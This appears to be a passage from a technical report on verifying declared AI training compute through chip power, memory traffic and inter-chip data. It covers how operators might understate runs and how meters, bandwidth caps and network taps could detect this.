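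The verifier also has to know the clock speed at which the operator ran the job. Otherwise, the operator could run the declared job at a low clock speed and voltage, which uses less energy, let the verifier re-run it at a higher speed and voltage, and use the energy difference for undeclared work.

If voltage changes the energy per operation by the assumed factor of 1.5, a job that uses 2.19 pJ per operation at the higher voltage leaves an uncertainty of 0.73 pJ, not much better than the 1.09 pJ before the re-run, and β* stays at about 1. The true β* may be somewhat lower, because a slower clock also makes the declared job take longer, which leaves less time for other work.

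Besides the clock speed, the verifier has to know the voltage the chip uses at that speed. *Joule is FLOP* (2026), which models the energy use of NVIDIA's B200, reports that when the chip reaches its power limit, voltage drops much less than clock speed. A verifier who assumed that the two fell in proportion would get the energy badly wrong. The chip's table of voltages and frequencies would provide the correct voltage.

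There are three possible ways to establish the clock speed, but a verifier can't yet use any of them:

- The chip could report its clock speed in a form that the verifier can authenticate.
- The facility could lock its clocks at an agreed speed, although the verifier would need some assurance that they stayed locked.
- An antenna beside the rack could pick up the clock, because a circuit that switches at a given frequency also radiates at that frequency.

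A later paper, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), describes the bound as tightening sharply once the verifier can re-run the declared work. This holds only if the verifier also knows the clock speed, so for now the 0.34 in the table is a target for future equipment.

The figure of 0.51 pJ per operation comes from multiplying zeros, but an operator hiding computation would want useful results. Kimpson and colleagues therefore substitute the energy they measured for a layer of a trained language model processing real text, which was at least 2.53 pJ per operation. Each spare joule can then power only about a fifth as many undeclared operations, and β* falls from 0.34 to 0.071.

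This is the largest proportional reduction in the table, and it rests on two configurations of one layer of one model. Kimpson and colleagues don't claim that all useful computation uses this much energy. An operator with better-optimised software might get closer to the 1.5 pJ that their matrix tests suggest for int8, and at 1.5 pJ β* would be about 0.12.

**Narrowing the idle power.** The lowest idle reading, 62.9 watts, came from a cold chip that hadn't yet loaded a program. A chip working throughout the period can't be in that state. Leaving out the readings taken before the chip had its program and data in memory raises the lower end of the idle range to 73.4 watts. The width of the range, including the allowance for meter error, shrinks from 41.2 to 31.3 watts, and β* falls to 0.059.

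About 70% of this bound still comes from uncertainty about idle power. If the verifier could read idle power directly through a trusted channel, only the meter's error would remain, and β* would be 0.030. This would help little if the verifier hadn't re-run the declared work, because the uncertainty about that work would still be large.

Whether these values are low enough depends on the threshold. In the example, re-running the work at a known clock speed would rule out a second run of 10^26 operations. But even the last row of the table allows 1.2×10^25 undeclared operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. A direct reading of idle power would reduce this to about 5×10^24. These amounts would increase in proportion to the size of the declared run.

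### Limits of the bound

β* combines several worst cases that may not be able to occur together. It assumes that the declared work uses as little energy as possible, the idle power is at its lowest and the undeclared work is at its cheapest, all on the same chip in the same period. It also assumes peak rates that real programs don't reach. The fastest fp16 and int8 programs in the experiments ran at 247 and 308 trillion operations per second, which would make γ only 1.25 and β* 0.91. A test run established a lower limit of 0.41 for the amount that an operator can really hide from a meter when the verifier has also checked the declared format. Even that is a large amount, equal to the whole output of a chip at 41% utilisation.

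Multiplying zeros draws the least power of any declared work, but it would be a strange job to declare, and a real training job would leave less room to hide undeclared computation. An operator could still submit a useless job as cover, and a verifier who looked only at the power meter wouldn't notice.

In one respect, 1.16 may be too low, because the measured energy ranges leave out most of the effect of voltage even though Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator controls the clock. If a lower voltage cut the energy used by the least energy-intensive declared and undeclared operations by a third, as a factor of 1.5 implies, β* would rise to about 1.5. This calculation again ignores the time lost to the slower clock.

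An inspector would also be more likely to use a meter on the power supply than the chip's own counter. The meter's readings would include conversion losses and cooling, and any uncertainty about these would add to b. In the last row of the table, another 50 watts of uncertainty per chip would double β*, from 0.059 to 0.12.

Kimpson and colleagues derived the bound for a single chip and leave its extension to a whole facility as an open problem. Chips in a data centre share power supplies and cooling, and the operator can choose which chip does which part of the declared work. Baker and colleagues give a simple example of how a dishonest operator could exploit that choice. Suppose one server's power reading is consistent with either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and another's is consistent with either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator claims to have run 100 operations of A on the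 first server and 100 of B on the second, but actually ran B on the first and A on the second, completing 200 operations of each. That covers the declared work and leaves 200 operations undeclared. The verifier could prevent this by accepting only efficient allocations of jobs to servers, but would first have to know how well each server runs each job.

Finally, β uses only the total energy and ignores how power changed over time. In the model, the energy per operation and the idle power can change freely from moment to moment, so a detailed trace adds nothing to the total. But real chips can change their power only so fast and can never exceed their peak rate, and an operator might have declared when each job would run. If it declared a job for the daytime and an idle cluster at night, the verifier could apply the much lower limit for idle chips to the night-time readings, instead of one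 limit to the whole day. Kimpson and colleagues expect that modelling such constraints could give a tighter bound, but they haven't calculated one. Traces can also reveal the rhythm of training, which *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested on simulated data, but the number of operations can't be worked out from that rhythm.

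## Data moved between the chip and its memory

A chip uses part of its energy to fetch numbers from memory, and it can count this traffic directly, in bytes. The count can be very accurate, but each byte may be used in a single operation or in more than a thousand. Memory traffic is therefore a less reliable guide to training compute than chip-hours, although it is more useful for identifying the kind of work a chip is doing.

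### What crosses to memory

An accelerator stores data at several distances from its arithmetic units. Each block of units has a small, fast store called shared memory, and all the blocks share a larger one, the L2 cache. Main memory is farther away and larger. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lists 164 KB of shared memory per block and 40 MB of L2 cache for an A100 with 80 GB of main memory. The chip fetches a number from main memory only if the nearer stores don't have it. A memory-traffic meter counts these fetches and the data the chip writes back. If the chip fetches a number once and uses it a hundred times while it stays in the cache, the meter counts it once.

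The main traffic in training consists of weights (the model's parameters), activations, gradients (the corrections to the weights) and optimiser state (running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter). The amount of memory each takes up does not reliably indicate how much traffic it causes. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes a setup for training the language model DeepSeek-V3 that needs 199.5 GB per chip, including 131 GB for activations and 32 GB for optimiser state. But the chip uses the optimiser state only once per training step, when it updates the weights.

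The training text itself adds very little to memory traffic. At four bytes per token, the 16.7 trillion tokens of the example run take up 67 terabytes, which one H100 could read from its memory in 20 seconds.

### How accurately a chip can count bytes

Panigrahy, Kota and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring GPU Memory Traffic on the NVIDIA GB10 Without C2C Telemetry*, tested byte counts on a chip for desktop AI computers. While a test program moved a known volume of data, a separate program read five counters in the L2 cache every 10 milliseconds. The counts were off by at most 0.28% on a computer whose display also used the memory, and by at most 0.005% on one without a display. Re-reading a block of data that fitted in the cache added almost nothing to the count.

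The result depends on choosing the right counter. A counter of all reads from the L2 cache would have included the re-reads. Another candidate counted address translations, each of which could represent from 2,055 to 3,690 bytes. NVIDIA's standard "memory utilisation" reading measures the share of time the memory was busy, not how much data it moved. Even the five chosen counters recorded 15% more writes than expected for one type of memory allocation, and the researchers could not establish why.

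Measuring a large training job is harder. In *Chopper*, Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (2025) could collect only two or three counters at a time while training a language model on eight AMD accelerators. Collecting them also forced programs that would normally overlap to run one after another. This may be one reason published byte counts for training runs are rare.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline model

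To convert bytes into operations, a verifier needs the job's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations the chip performs per byte moved to or from main memory:

operations = bytes × arithmetic intensity

Intensity also limits how fast a job can run. In the roofline model, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) sets it out, the limit is the smaller of two rates:

attainable rate = min(peak rate, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

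An H100's memory can deliver 3.35 terabytes per second, according to *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024). Dividing the chip's peak bf16 rate of 989 trillion operations per second by this bandwidth gives about 295 operations per byte. If a job does fewer operations per byte than that, the arithmetic units have to wait for data. At 100 operations per byte, a job could reach at most 335 trillion operations per second, or 34% of the peak.

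Multiplying two large matrices is at the favourable end. For two bf16 matrices with n rows and n columns:

- operations: 2n³
- bytes: at least 6n², to read two matrices and write one, at two bytes per number
- arithmetic intensity: at most n/3 operations per byte

For n = 4,096, this is 1,365 operations per byte.

By contrast, generating text for one user has low arithmetic intensity. The model produces one token at a time, and the chip has to read every weight again for each token. A bf16 weight takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the intensity is about one operation per byte. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters, which reads 140 GB to generate a single token. At this intensity, an H100 can reach only about 0.3% of its peak rate.

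Panigrahy and colleagues measured both kinds of work in a single request to the language model Mistral 7B. The chip moved 49.5 GB to process a prompt of 1,510 tokens, and read 14.5 GB for every token of the answer. Assuming two operations per parameter per token, the chip did about 430 operations per byte moved when processing the prompt and about one when generating the answer. Generating four tokens therefore moved more data than processing the whole prompt, but took less than 1/300 of the arithmetic.

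### How engineering choices change the reading

The two calculations are special cases of one formula. If a chip multiplies the activations for M tokens by a weight matrix with K rows and N columns, all in bf16, the highest possible intensity is:

arithmetic intensity = 1 ÷ (1/M + 1/N + 1/K)

The table applies it to a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. The last column is the roofline limit for an H100.

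| Choice | Operations per byte | Highest possible utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens at once | 1,365 | 100% |
| The same in fp8 | 2,731 | 100% |
| The same in bf16, with the matrix split across 8 chips | 410 | 100% |
| 128 tokens at once | 120 | 41% |
| 64 tokens at once | 62 | 21% |
| 1 token at a time | 1 | 0.3% |

Switching to fp8 halves the bytes moved without changing the number of operations. Splitting the matrix across eight chips more than triples the total memory traffic, because every chip has to read all the activations.

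The row for 128 tokens is relevant to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of 256 experts per token, so each expert receives 128 tokens if 4,096 are spread evenly. For a weight matrix of the same size, the chip then moves about eleven times as many bytes per operation as it would if all 4,096 tokens used the same weights. *SonicMoE* (2025) finds that bytes per operation rise further as developers make the experts smaller or use a smaller share of them for each token. A conversion factor calibrated on one model could therefore be badly wrong for another.

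Software can also change the traffic without changing the result. FlashAttention, a method from 2022, combines the steps of the attention calculation into one program (a fused kernel). As Kurzynski and colleagues explain, it works on small tiles that fit on the chip and recalculates some intermediate results instead of storing them in main memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with 4,096 tokens in which the standard method moves 138 MB and FlashAttention moves about 4 MB, raising the intensity from 62 to 2,048 operations per byte.

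Those figures are theoretical minimums. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) reports that memory bandwidth still tends to limit FlashAttention until texts reach roughly 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, which suggests that real programs move more data than calculated. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Wavelet Convolutions via I/O-Aware Reformulation* (2026) used hardware counters to confirm the predicted saving in a different type of neural network, where a fused kernel reduced memory traffic by a factor of 2.5 to 2.7.

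Recomputing values inside a fused kernel adds operations but reduces memory traffic. Recomputing all the activations for the backward pass increases both, because the chip has to read the weights again.

Memory traffic also depends on the size of the cache. Karfakis and colleagues predicted the memory traffic of 99 training and inference jobs on A100s from the details of each job. Their average error was 5.3% when they modelled the real L2 cache, 43.5% when they assumed an unlimited one and 263% when they assumed no cache. A verifier who knows exactly what ran can therefore predict the memory traffic well, but inferring an unknown job from its traffic is much less certain.

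Cache size also sets a rough ceiling on intensity. Suppose the chip's cache holds a square block of the output with b numbers on each side. Each step fetches 2b new numbers and performs b² multiply-adds, or 2b² operations. That is b operations per number fetched, or b/2 per byte in bf16. A 40 MB cache can hold a block with b ≈ 4,500, so the ceiling is about 2,200 operations per byte.

### The example run in bytes

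The 70 million chip-hours of the example run set an upper limit on its memory traffic. If the memory of every H100 worked at full speed throughout, the chips would move 8.5×10^23 bytes, and the run's 10^26 operations would average 118 operations per byte moved. A run with a lower average could not reach 40% utilisation on these chips.

The best measurement from large training runs is in the 2023 paper *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, which counted operations and bytes while training models with 22 billion and 175 billion parameters. It found intensities of more than 180 operations per byte. The figure needs some caution, because the paper also puts the chip's balance point near one operation per byte. At a peak rate of 191.5 trillion operations per second, that balance point would require a memory bandwidth of about 190 terabytes per second, more than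 fifty times the H100's.

| Basis for the estimate | Operations per byte | Data moved for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| H100 memory at full speed throughout | 118 | 850 zettabytes |
| Training runs on Frontier | 180 | 560 zettabytes |
| Mistral 7B processing a prompt | 430 | 230 zettabytes |
| Ideal multiplication of 4,096-row matrices | 1,365 | 73 zettabytes |

The highest value is nearly twelve times the lowest. Processing a prompt resembles only the forward pass of training, so the true figure for a modern run could be above or below 230 zettabytes. If a verifier assumed 180 operations per byte and the run achieved 430, the verifier would estimate 4.2×10^25 operations, less than half the true number. As with chip-hours, an operator can lower the measured memory traffic by improving its software.

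The ceiling on operations from cache size doesn't help much, because it is about five times the ceiling from chip-hours alone. At 2,200 operations per byte, 560 zettabytes of memory traffic could correspond to 1.2×10^27 operations, while the chip-hours ceiling is 2.5×10^26.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes the conversion worse because much of the work is text generation. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts 2 operations per parameter for generating each token and 6 for learning from it, so generation is a quarter of the total. If a second, fixed model also scores every answer, as in one version of the formula in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the total rises to 10 and generation's share falls to a fifth.

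Generation takes far more of the time. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) measured it at 65–72% of each training step. In *History Rhymes* (2025), it took 84–91% of the time when answers were limited to 16,000 tokens, and more than 95% with limits of 32,000 or above.

The traffic from generation depends on how many answers the chip works on at once and how long they are. Answers in the same batch share each reading of the weights, but each has its own key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for all its earlier tokens:

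bytes read per token = weight bytes ÷ batch size + cache bytes per earlier token × number of earlier tokens

*The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (2026) compared this formula with hardware counters on NVIDIA's GH200. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the average error was 0.05% after adjustments of about 0.2%.

To generate a token, Mistral 7B reads about 14.2 GB of weights, plus 131 KB of cache for each earlier token. When it generates 64 answers at once, they share each read of the weights. With an average of 1,500 earlier tokens per answer, each new token then requires 0.42 GB of memory traffic, or 34 operations per byte. With 8,000 earlier tokens, this falls to 11 operations per byte. If the learning phase runs at 180 operations per byte and generation makes up a quarter of all operations, generation accounts for 64% of the traffic in the first case and 84% in the second.

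These intensities can also show how the example run's reading would change if half of its operations were reinforcement learning:

| Make-up of the run | Data moved | Verifier's estimate at 180 operations per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 560 zettabytes | 10^26 |
| Half reinforcement learning, 1,500 earlier tokens | 850 zettabytes | 1.5×10^26 |
| Half reinforcement learning, 8,000 earlier tokens | 1,600 zettabytes | 2.9×10^26 |

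All three runs perform 10^26 operations.

Reinforcement learning could realistically account for half of a model's training compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, assumes 5–20% utilisation for reinforcement learning in its cost estimates, compared with 15–35% for pretraining. At 5–20% utilisation, the 7 million chip-hours of reinforcement learning behind Reflection's Beam model amount to between 2.8×10^24 and 1.1×10^25 operations, or 46–77% of the total for reinforcement learning and pretraining. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that the software company Cursor spent more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than was spent on pretraining the base model. The article extends this to frontier laboratories in general, but one company's disclosure is thin evidence for that claim.

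Developers can also reduce the traffic from generation without changing what the model learns. In speculative decoding, a quick method guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them all in one pass over its weights. The chip therefore reads the weights fewer times, but wrong guesses add operations. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* found that speculative decoding made generation 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast, with no visible effect on the model's accuracy during training.

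A direct operation counter can also overstate the useful work done during generation. When Karfakis and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on an A100 with small batches, padding raised the number of matrix operations to up to 64 times the useful number. Large batches mostly avoid this, but batches shrink towards the end of a generation phase, when only the longest answers are unfinished.

### Limiting inference and identifying the type of work

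Memory traffic is more useful for limiting inference. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a chip without a valid licence could restrict its memory transfers and leave its other functions intact. If an H100's bandwidth were cut to a quarter, the chip would generate text for a single user at a quarter of its normal speed. It could still multiply 4,096-row matrices at its peak rate, since that needs only 0.72 terabytes per second. But a training run at 180 operations per byte and 40% utilisation needs 2.2 terabytes per second, so the restriction would slow that too.

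An allowance in bytes limits the number of tokens only loosely, because the operator can enlarge the batch. With 1,500 earlier tokens in each text, a petabyte of traffic is enough for Mistral 7B to generate about 69,000 tokens one at a time, or 2.4 million in batches of 64. But batching doesn't reduce the cache traffic per token, so no batch size could raise the total above about 5 million. To exceed that, the operator would have to shorten the texts or shrink the cache, for example by storing it in fewer bits.

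The byte count, combined with an operation count, also helps identify the type of work. Heim and colleagues list memory-bandwidth utilisation among the data that some cloud companies already collect and could use to classify jobs. They expect that customers could alter their jobs to disguise them, though this would probably reduce performance.

An operator could disguise training as text generation by adding useless memory reads, and the roofline model gives a rough idea of how much this would slow the training run. A run at 180 operations per byte and 40% utilisation already uses two-thirds of an H100's memory bandwidth. It could add about half as much traffic again before slowing down, which would lower it to 118 operations per byte. To match text generation at 34 operations per byte, it would have to run at less than 12% utilisation and take about three and a half times as many chip-hours.

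## Data sent between chips

Memory traffic stays within one accelerator's package, but large training runs also send data between chips, and hardware can count those bytes too. The count is a very poor measure of training compute because an operator can cut the traffic by a factor of thousands without changing the number of operations. But it can help show which chips worked on the same job, which no meter on a single chip can do.

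### Why chips exchange data

A single H100 at 40% utilisation would need about 8,000 years to perform the 10^26 operations of the example run, so thousands of chips have to share the work. The model also has to be split across chips. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, counts 16 bytes of memory per parameter in a typical training setup, for the weights, gradients and optimiser state. A model with 535 billion parameters therefore needs 8.6 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 44 B200s even without activations.

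Developers divide the work in four main ways and often combine them:

| Method | What each chip or group of chips holds | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A full copy of the model (a replica) and its own share of the text | Gradients, once per training step |
| Tensor parallelism | Part of every large weight matrix | Partial results, several times per layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the model's layers | Activations to the next group, error signals to the previous one |
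| Expert parallelism | Some experts of a mixture-of-experts model | Each token's activations to its experts, and the results back |

In data parallelism, the replicas average their gradients after every step so that they all make the same correction. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) explains that this constant exchange is why developers normally train large models in one data centre. A variant called fully sharded data parallelism saves memory by dividing the weights among the chips, which then have to send each other weights as well as gradients.

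The parallelism method affects what the chips send more than how many operations they perform. Wojdyla's team found that expert parallelism let it train a model with 535 billion parameters instead of 360 billion. Both models use about 23 billion parameters per token, so 6ND gives about the same number of operations per token.

Traffic also grows with the size of the cluster. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with present technology, data movement would make runs limited to three months inefficient above 2×10^28 operations. That is 200 times as many operations as in the example run, so data movement does not yet limit runs near the legal thresholds.

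### What a counter on each link registers

An H100 can send up to 450 GB/s over NVLink to the other chips in its server (usually seven) and about 64 GB/s over PCIe to the host computer. The data-centre network typically carries 50 GB/s (400 gigabits per second) for each chip.

The chip's NVLink counter measures traffic from tensor parallelism and any other exchange that the operator keeps inside the server. Its PCIe counter measures training data coming in and saved copies of the model going out. In a typical H100 server, the network card also connects through PCIe, so the same counter includes gradients sent to other servers and doesn't separate them from the other traffic. A network switch measures only traffic between servers.

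These boundaries depend on the hardware. Wojdyla's team trained on racks in which NVLink joins 72 chips. On eight-chip servers, much of the same traffic would cross the network and show up on network counters instead of NVLink counters, even if the model were unchanged. A verifier who adds up readings also has to avoid counting a message several times, because the sender, the receiver and every switch between them can each record it.

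### From bytes to operations

For data parallelism, the conversion is short. Suppose the model has N parameters, each replica processes t tokens per step, and each gradient takes up two bytes. In the usual method, the replicas form a ring and pass pieces of the gradients around it twice, first to add them up and then to distribute the totals. With R replicas, each one sends 2(R − 1)/R times the size of the gradients, which is close to twice their size when R is large:

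- bytes sent per replica per step: 2 × 2N = 4N
- operations per replica per step: 6Nt
- bytes per operation: 4N ÷ 6Nt = 2/(3t)

The size of the model cancels out, so the bytes sent per operation depend only on the number of tokens between exchanges. At t = 8,192, the replicas send about 8×10^-5 bytes per operation, and the example run sends 8.1 zettabytes. If they synchronise every 500 steps instead of every step, the total falls 500-fold, to 16 exabytes (thousandths of a zettabyte), while the chips still perform 10^26 operations.

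Even with an exchange at every step, t can be far larger than 8,192. The trillion-parameter model in the example needs 16 terabytes of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, so each replica needs at least 200 H100s with 80 GB each, and 25,000 chips can hold up to 125 replicas. DeepSeek-V3 trained on batches of 63 million tokens, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). At that batch size, each of the 125 replicas would process 504,000 tokens per step, and the traffic would be 1.3×10^-6 bytes per operation.

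Tensor parallelism depends on different quantities. In the standard scheme, the chips that share a layer add up their partial results four times per step, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. Each time, they combine t × d numbers, where d is the model's width, the number of values that represent one token inside the model. With T chips and two bytes per number:

- bytes sent by all T chips per layer: 4 × 4td(T − 1) = 16td(T − 1)
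- operations per layer, with about 12d² parameters: 6 × 12d² × t = 72d²t
- bytes per operation: 2(T − 1)/(9d)

Tensor parallelism across eight chips sends 1.9×10^-4 bytes per operation for a model with a width of 8,192. This ratio doesn't depend on the number of tokens, and it is lower for wider models. At this ratio, an H100 running at 40% utilisation would have to send 75 GB/s, which NVLink can carry but a 400-gigabit network connection (50 GB/s) cannot. Developers therefore tend to keep tensor parallelism inside the server.

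| Arrangement | Bytes per operation | Data sent for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism, 8 chips, width 8,192 | 1.9×10^-4 | 19 zettabytes |
| Data parallelism, 8,192 tokens per replica | 8.1×10^-5 | 8.1 zettabytes |
| Data parallelism, 504,000 tokens per replica | 1.3×10^-6 | 130 exabytes |
| Data parallelism, 8,192 tokens per replica, synchronised every 500 steps | 1.6×10^-7 | 16 exabytes |

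A real training run combines several methods of splitting work across chips, so its total traffic depends on how they are combined. Unlike a count of clock cycles, a measure of traffic doesn't put an upper limit on the number of operations performed, because a chip working alone can perform any number of operations without sending data.

### Training with less communication

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own replica of the model for many steps, then sends the total change in its weights. A second optimiser averages the changes from all sites and applies the result to the shared model. According to Epoch AI, the 2023 experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance.

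That loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI cites a later study in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5, and extrapolates that training across 10,000 sites would need about six times as many operations as centralised training. An operation counter would therefore record more operations for an operator who reduces communication this way.

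More recent results suggest the penalty can be smaller. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 9 billion parameters with eight separate groups of chips. The models did as well on text and image tests as models trained with ordinary data parallelism. The method divides the model into 24 fragments and sends one at each step while training continues, so no group has to wait for the others.

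The team also simulated how much bandwidth a 5-billion-parameter model would need between eight data centres for its chips to spend 90% of their time computing. With one second of computation per step, ordinary data parallelism needed 183 gigabits per second. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.0, or 0.75 when the sites sent 4 bits per value instead of 16. In a real test with a 12-billion-parameter model, eight groups spread across the United States trained about as fast as they would have in one building, while ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than ten times slower. Douillard and colleagues call this comparison somewhat contrived, because anyone planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth in advance.

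*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest training run over the public internet. Anyone with at least eight B200s could join, and up to 20 participants contributed at a time. The model has 72 billion parameters and trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8×10^23 operations. Participants exchanged updates every 30 steps and sent only 64 of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. They stored the rest and added it to later updates. A round averaged 20 minutes of computation and 70 seconds of communication. INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet run, trained a model with only 10 billion parameters but needed 8.3 minutes of communication for every 38 minutes of computation.

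At that compression, each Covenant-72B participant uploaded about 2 GB per round while its chips performed 5.1×10^18 operations, or 3.9×10^-10 bytes per operation. This is about 200,000 times less than data parallelism with 8,192 tokens per replica. Each participant also downloaded updates from up to 19 others, so metering incoming data would give a reading up to 19 times as high as metering outgoing data. The paper's bandwidth figures seem inconsistent, because uploading 2 GB at its stated limit of 110 megabits per second would take 143 seconds, twice the reported time for the whole exchange.

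It is unclear how much further the traffic can fall. In simulations of a small task, Reddy found that updates needed about 5 bits per value, although 1 bit was enough for a small language model early in training. Douillard and colleagues found almost no degradation at 4 bits, but at 2 bits the model's loss rose by 32%. Covenant-72B also used 2 bits and still performed about as well as centrally trained models of similar size, perhaps because its training process saved the unsent part of each update for later ones.

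Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites because the chips that generate answers need updated weights only from time to time and send back little more than text. In INTELLECT-2, a training run described by Epoch AI, more than 800 machines generated answers for a 32-billion-parameter model, using four times as much compute as the chips that updated the model. A growing share of training compute may therefore involve very little traffic between sites.

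All these methods reduce traffic between groups of chips, not within them. The eight chips of a Covenant-72B participant divided the model among themselves and had to exchange weights and gradients at every step. This traffic was roughly 2×10^-5 bytes per operation, by the same kind of calculation as above, which is tens of thousands of times as much as the participant sent over the internet. An NVLink counter would have shown heavy training traffic while the internet connection carried almost none.

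### Who could train this way

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large cloud companies that spread a run over several of their own sites from communities that train over the internet without central control. The cloud companies have enough chips for a very large run. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centres first. Such sites are hard to hide, and a verifier could look for the fibre connections between them.

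Training runs over the internet are harder to monitor but much smaller. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier models. It also estimated that these runs were growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, but doubted that volunteers and small companies could gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

Training runs over the internet are closer to the legal compute thresholds than to the frontier. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, so one more year of 20-fold growth would bring an internet run to that threshold. The gap to the frontier also looks smaller than Epoch AI's comparison suggests, because Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations.

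### Limits on bandwidth and cluster size

Some proposals would restrict communication instead of metering it. In the "fixed set" that Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND suggested in 2024, the manufacturer would assemble chips into a pod with fast links between them and only slow links to the outside. A chip would test for unauthorised changes, such as an extra chip in the pod, and stop working if it found any. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chips in large clusters fail regularly, so the operator would need a secure way to replace failed chips.

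Their alternative is an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip can communicate with. Each chip would check the cryptographic identity of the chips it connects to and block connections beyond the cap, which a regulator could change later. But in a ring, each chip exchanges gradients with only two neighbours, however many chips take part. To limit the size of a run, a cap would have to apply to the whole connected group or to the total bandwidth.

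Ansari describes a proposal to restrict communication outside a pod to less than 1 GB/s. The proposal came out of a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of what limit would prevent frontier training while allowing legitimate supercomputing.

The example run suggests that a limit of 1 GB/s may be too high. With 125 replicas and 63 million tokens per batch, a step takes 38 seconds. Each replica sends 4 terabytes per step, which is 105 GB/s, or only 0.5 GB/s for each of its 200 chips. If the limit applied to each chip and a pod could hold a replica, ordinary data parallelism would stay under the limit on average, although bursts of traffic might slow the run.

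Smaller pods might not make much difference. If each replica consisted of 25 eight-chip servers, with about five layers of width 25,600 per server, pipeline parallelism between servers would add less than 0.2 GB/s of traffic per chip.

A limit of 1 GB/s for an entire 200-chip pod would be far stricter, but synchronising every 500 steps would reduce the traffic to 0.2 GB/s. The run would then need more operations. Extending Epoch AI's extrapolation to 125 sites gives about 2.6 times as many, though the newer experiments suggest that this may be too high. A strict bandwidth limit would make a large run more expensive without necessarily preventing it.

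An operator could also evade the limit. O'Gara and colleagues note that a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between supposedly separate clusters, whereas defeating a meter on each chip would mean tampering with every chip. The operator could also route data through PCIe and the host computer, though this would be slower.

The revoked US executive order also used networking to define which clusters had to be reported. Its test combined a capacity of 10^20 operations per second with links of 100 gigabits per second. About 100,000 H100s reach that capacity at their dense bf16 peak, or half as many in fp8. The networking condition separated clusters that could train one large model from collections of chips that only shared an owner.

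In simulations by Douillard and colleagues, ordinary data parallelism between two data centres needed 104 gigabits per second, close to the order's figure, while Decoupled DiLoCo needed 1.7. These figures are for a small model, but they show how an operator could link two clusters, each below the capacity threshold, over a connection too slow for them to count as one. A future test would need to add up the capacity of clusters joined by much slower links, or drop the networking condition and count all the chips one operator controls.

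### Which chips worked on one job

An operator can understate a training run by leaving out some of the chips that took part, even if the operation count on every chip is correct. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want verifiers to know how a cluster was connected and which devices it included. Chips that exchange gradients at every step are training the same model, whatever the operator declares.

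A byte counter records only how much a chip sent, so the verifier also needs the data's source and destination to establish this. Network cards and switches can detect only the devices directly connected to them, so the verifier would have to combine records from across the cluster to map it completely. NVIDIA's management software can already give operators much of this information. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that such software would be secure enough against an operator who wanted to falsify the map. Data centres also mix equipment and software from different suppliers.

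Proving that two clusters did not work together is harder. During the training of Covenant-72B, a group of eight chips uploaded 2 GB every 21 minutes, an average of 1.6 MB/s. Two clusters could therefore train one model together while exchanging less data than ordinary internet traffic, so a verifier would have to account for nearly all the data sent between them. This is easiest where the operator has no reason to connect the clusters.

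Traffic patterns also help classify jobs. Ansari reports that classifiers using network bandwidth, power, chip activity and memory bandwidth recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model types. Nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their jobs, and they become less accurate when a run is spread over several cloud providers. Linking chips to a job doesn't show how many operations each chip performed for it. Measuring that would still require a count attached to the data.

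### Network taps

A network tap copies the data that chips exchange, so the verifier can examine its content as well as its volume. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al.) proposes taps, inspected by both sides of an agreement, that would intercept data between accelerators and pass it on for confidential analysis. The analysis would look for discrepancies with the declared work. For example, an operator who claimed to be serving customers would have to explain why the chips were exchanging gradients.

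The main attraction is that inspectors could add some versions to existing chips without trusting the chips themselves. The strongest versions would need new hardware next to the chip, such as the interlock that Petrie and Aarne propose for tracking operations across a cluster. Baker and colleagues list three things that developers of the system would still have to provide:

- a method for checking, from the intercepted data and the programs sent to the chips, that a cluster ran only the declared work
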